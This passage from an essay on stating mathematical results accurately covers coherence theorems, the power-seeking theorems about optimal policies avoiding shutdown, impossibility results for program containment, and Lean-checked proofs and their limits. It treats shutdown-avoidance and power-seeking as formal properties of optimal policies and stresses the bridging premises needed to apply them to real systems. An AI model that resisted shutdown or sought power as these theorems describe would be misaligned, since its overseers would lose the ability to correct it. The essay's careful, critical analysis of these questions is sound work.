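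For coherence, the first step, choosing a theorem, matters most because advocates often cite a whole family of them. The sentence in the table uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which is not about wasted resources. The simplest counterexample to the overstated version is the collector with the egg and the album, who has a preferential gap but plans ahead and never wastes anything. Her preferences violate Completeness, so the accurate sentence states that axiom in full and gives only the number of the others. A writer who goes on to discuss AI has to add the bridging premise that advanced systems will have complete preferences, and can cite measurements of language models as partial evidence. If an AI has preferential gaps, no single utility function represents its preferences, but the theorem doesn't show whether it will lose anything.

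The power-seeking sentence uses "at least as many" where most summaries use "most", because the theorem allows ties. It also uses "arrangements of the rewards" instead of "goals", because a reader who sees "most goals" will probably think of the goals AI systems are likely to have. The three-state robot whose developers train it to switch itself off is a counterexample to the overstated version. The bridging premises are that trained systems plan much like a perfect planner and that training does not favour the arrangements in which shutdown is best.

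The words "for every program" are important in the containment sentence because some programs are easy to check. Anyone can see, for example, that the two-line program that prints n + 1 is harmless. If engineers restrict themselves to programs of a certain kind, the theorem does not settle whether a checker for that kind exists, so they would have to look for one.

A summary that is true but weaker than the theorem can also mislead. Suppose a company offers to sell a government a scanner that will correctly classify any program as harmful or harmless. An official who has heard only that "some programs are hard to predict" may think the company has made a breakthrough. From an accurate summary, the official would learn that no scanner can do this for programs of every kind and size.

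### Choosing which conditions to keep

Even the accurate sentences omit some of the theorems' assumptions. The one on containment does not mention unlimited memory, and the one on coherence does not name Continuity or Independence. A sentence that listed every assumption would be so long that many readers would skip it, and the others might not notice which assumptions could fail in the case they cared about.

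A vague hedge is shorter than a stated condition but less informative. "Optimal policies may tend to seek power" suggests doubt about the proof, which is sound. "Optimal policies tend to seek power in environments with certain symmetries" makes clear that the open question is whether a particular environment has those symmetries. Turner was right that an author can hedge too much, but the second wording states a hypothesis of the theorem and doesn't hedge the result.

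Shah's test is to state the hypotheses that a reader may not accept, so what a summary should state depends on who will read it. A machine-learning researcher reading about the power-seeking theorems most needs to know that they concern optimal policies, since the researcher's own systems rarely follow one. A legislator is more likely to read "most reward functions" as "probably", and needs to be told that the theorems do not give the probability that any real system will resist shutdown. For a safety engineer reading about containment, it matters much more that the result covers every program than that it assumes unlimited memory, because the engineer can choose which programs to run, but the limited memory of a real computer is little practical help.

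Brevity doesn't excuse every mistake in a summary. *FaithSieve* (2026) describes a method for evaluating mathematical proofs in which a checker scores how faithfully a formal statement represents a step of a proof. The checker rejects a statement that states the converse, assumes what it is supposed to show or changes the conclusion, however well it scores otherwise. The same rule is sensible for English summaries. A writer can often drop a technical condition without misleading anyone, but replacing "avoids shutdown in the model" with "takes power from people" changes the conclusion.

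### What a computer-checked proof settles

Mathematicians and AI systems increasingly write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement of a theorem, but someone still has to check that this statement means what a summary claims. Readers who are told that a theorem "is checked in Lean" may wrongly assume that the summary must be right as well.

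Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, illustrates the difference with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a properly written statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

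People would notice this error when nobody could prove the statement, but they could miss an error that makes a statement easier to prove. If the Lean version required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify. The statement would then be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on 20 November 2026, is a good example of how to check both parts. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers checked it within about a day. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. The volunteers put that statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people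 compiled the code, and several separate programs checked the proof. As a result, someone who wants to know what Alpöge proved can read the statement and its definitions without reading the proof.

Tao describes the same release as a proof of the *generalized* Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. The communities' certificate is for the original hypothesis, so citing a certificate for the generalized one would require a comparison of that statement too.

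The definitions can be the hardest part to check. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to a post on Xena, the relevant definitions alone take up about 5,600 lines, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully.

Sometimes the Lean code concerns a different theorem from the paper's main one. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. Xena reports that in about 38 of these cases the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the accompanying code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. A journalist who wrote that a computer had checked the proof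 of the conjecture would be making a claim that OpenAI did not make.

A computer-checked proof of the power-seeking theorems in Lean would confirm that their conclusions follow from the definitions of POWER, orbits and optimal policies. It would provide no evidence that trained systems behave like optimal policies, because the theorems are not about trained systems. That bridging premise would need the same evidence as it did before the proof was checked.

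### Do formal and informal statements match?

In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can tell when a Lean statement doesn't match the English it is supposed to translate. Four experts spent about eight person-months marking up 460 pairs of English and Lean statements, phrase by phrase, and found at least one defect in 296 of them. In one example, a textbook result covers both real and complex numbers, but the Lean version covers only complex ones. That version came from an expert-curated collection, and other experts noticed the problem later.

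OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the best of the eight models tested at locating defects, and it found every defect in 34.3% of the defective pairs. When a pair had two or more defects, it found them all only 4.5% of the time. The researchers also gave the models some pairs without the surrounding text, which made 85 of those pairs impossible to judge. The best model recognised only 28.2% of the 85, and the models often gave a definite verdict instead. People who judge a theorem from its title also risk reaching a verdict without the information they need.

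These statements came mostly from textbooks, and the models compared English with Lean, not a theorem with a newspaper's account of it. The results are still a reason not to rely on a model's assurance that a summary is faithful. A writer who uses a model could ask it to match each phrase of the summary with a phrase of the theorem, since a person can check a specific match more easily than an overall verdict.

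### Bounds on verified software

Summaries of proofs about software also need to state the proofs' limits. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that call functions in the libraries, and only inputs smaller than 64 MB. They show that these programs will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed check, in a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V, a type of processor.

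"Claude proved that 123 libraries are free of bugs" would overstate the result, because a library that never crashes could still have bugs, such as turning every photograph upside down. The guarantee also does not cover a 100 MB file, a function that none of the tests calls or a laptop with a different processor. Even on a RISC-V machine, the guarantee depends on the bridging premise that the real processor and operating system behave like the proof's model of them. Engineers can test this premise by running the same programs on the machine and comparing the results with the model's predictions.

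An accurate summary still conveys an impressive result: "Claude proved that test programs for 123 libraries cannot crash on inputs under 64 MB, in a model of one kind of computer." Even a short news item has room for the main limits on the result. EconoTimes stated them in one sentence below its headline.

### Checklists

NeurIPS, where Turner and colleagues published their 2021 paper, makes authors check some of this. Its *PaperChecklist* includes an item on whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. The guidance tells authors to state important assumptions and limitations in those sections, and allows them to mention aspirational goals if they make clear that the paper does not attain them. The 2021 *Checklist* also has an item on whether authors have stated all the assumptions behind their theoretical results.

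These items are useful but incomplete. Turner and colleagues could reasonably have answered yes to both, since their abstract mentions symmetries and their theorems list the conditions. Neither item mentions the title, from which many readers get their impression of a paper. The checklist also depends largely on authors' honesty and judgement. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) describes the checklist's purpose as helping authors to reflect. NeurIPS asks reviewers of theoretical papers to consider whether the assumptions are appropriate, but does not require them to verify every line of a proof.

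*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) reports a trial in which a language model gave authors feedback on their checklist answers. Over 70% of survey respondents found it useful, and 70% said they would revise their papers or answers. Their most common complaints were inaccuracy (20 of 52) and excessive strictness (14 of 52). Some authors made substantive changes, but the trial could not firmly establish that the assistant improved the papers. The researchers also found that authors could get better scores by inventing justifications.

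### Which practices have evidence behind them

Computer checking has the strongest support of these practices, but only for the step from a formal statement to its proof. Careful wording has some experimental support. The study of generics by Peters and colleagues found a small effect, though not for theorems. The evidence on checklists is mostly authors' own opinions of them.

Each of the nine steps guards against a mistake that someone has made or could easily make, but this does not show that writers who follow them will be better understood. The advice to put the main hypothesis in the summary sentence would be easy to test. Researchers could show one group of readers the title "Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power" and another group a version that includes the condition, then ask both groups whether the theorem applies to a particular chatbot.
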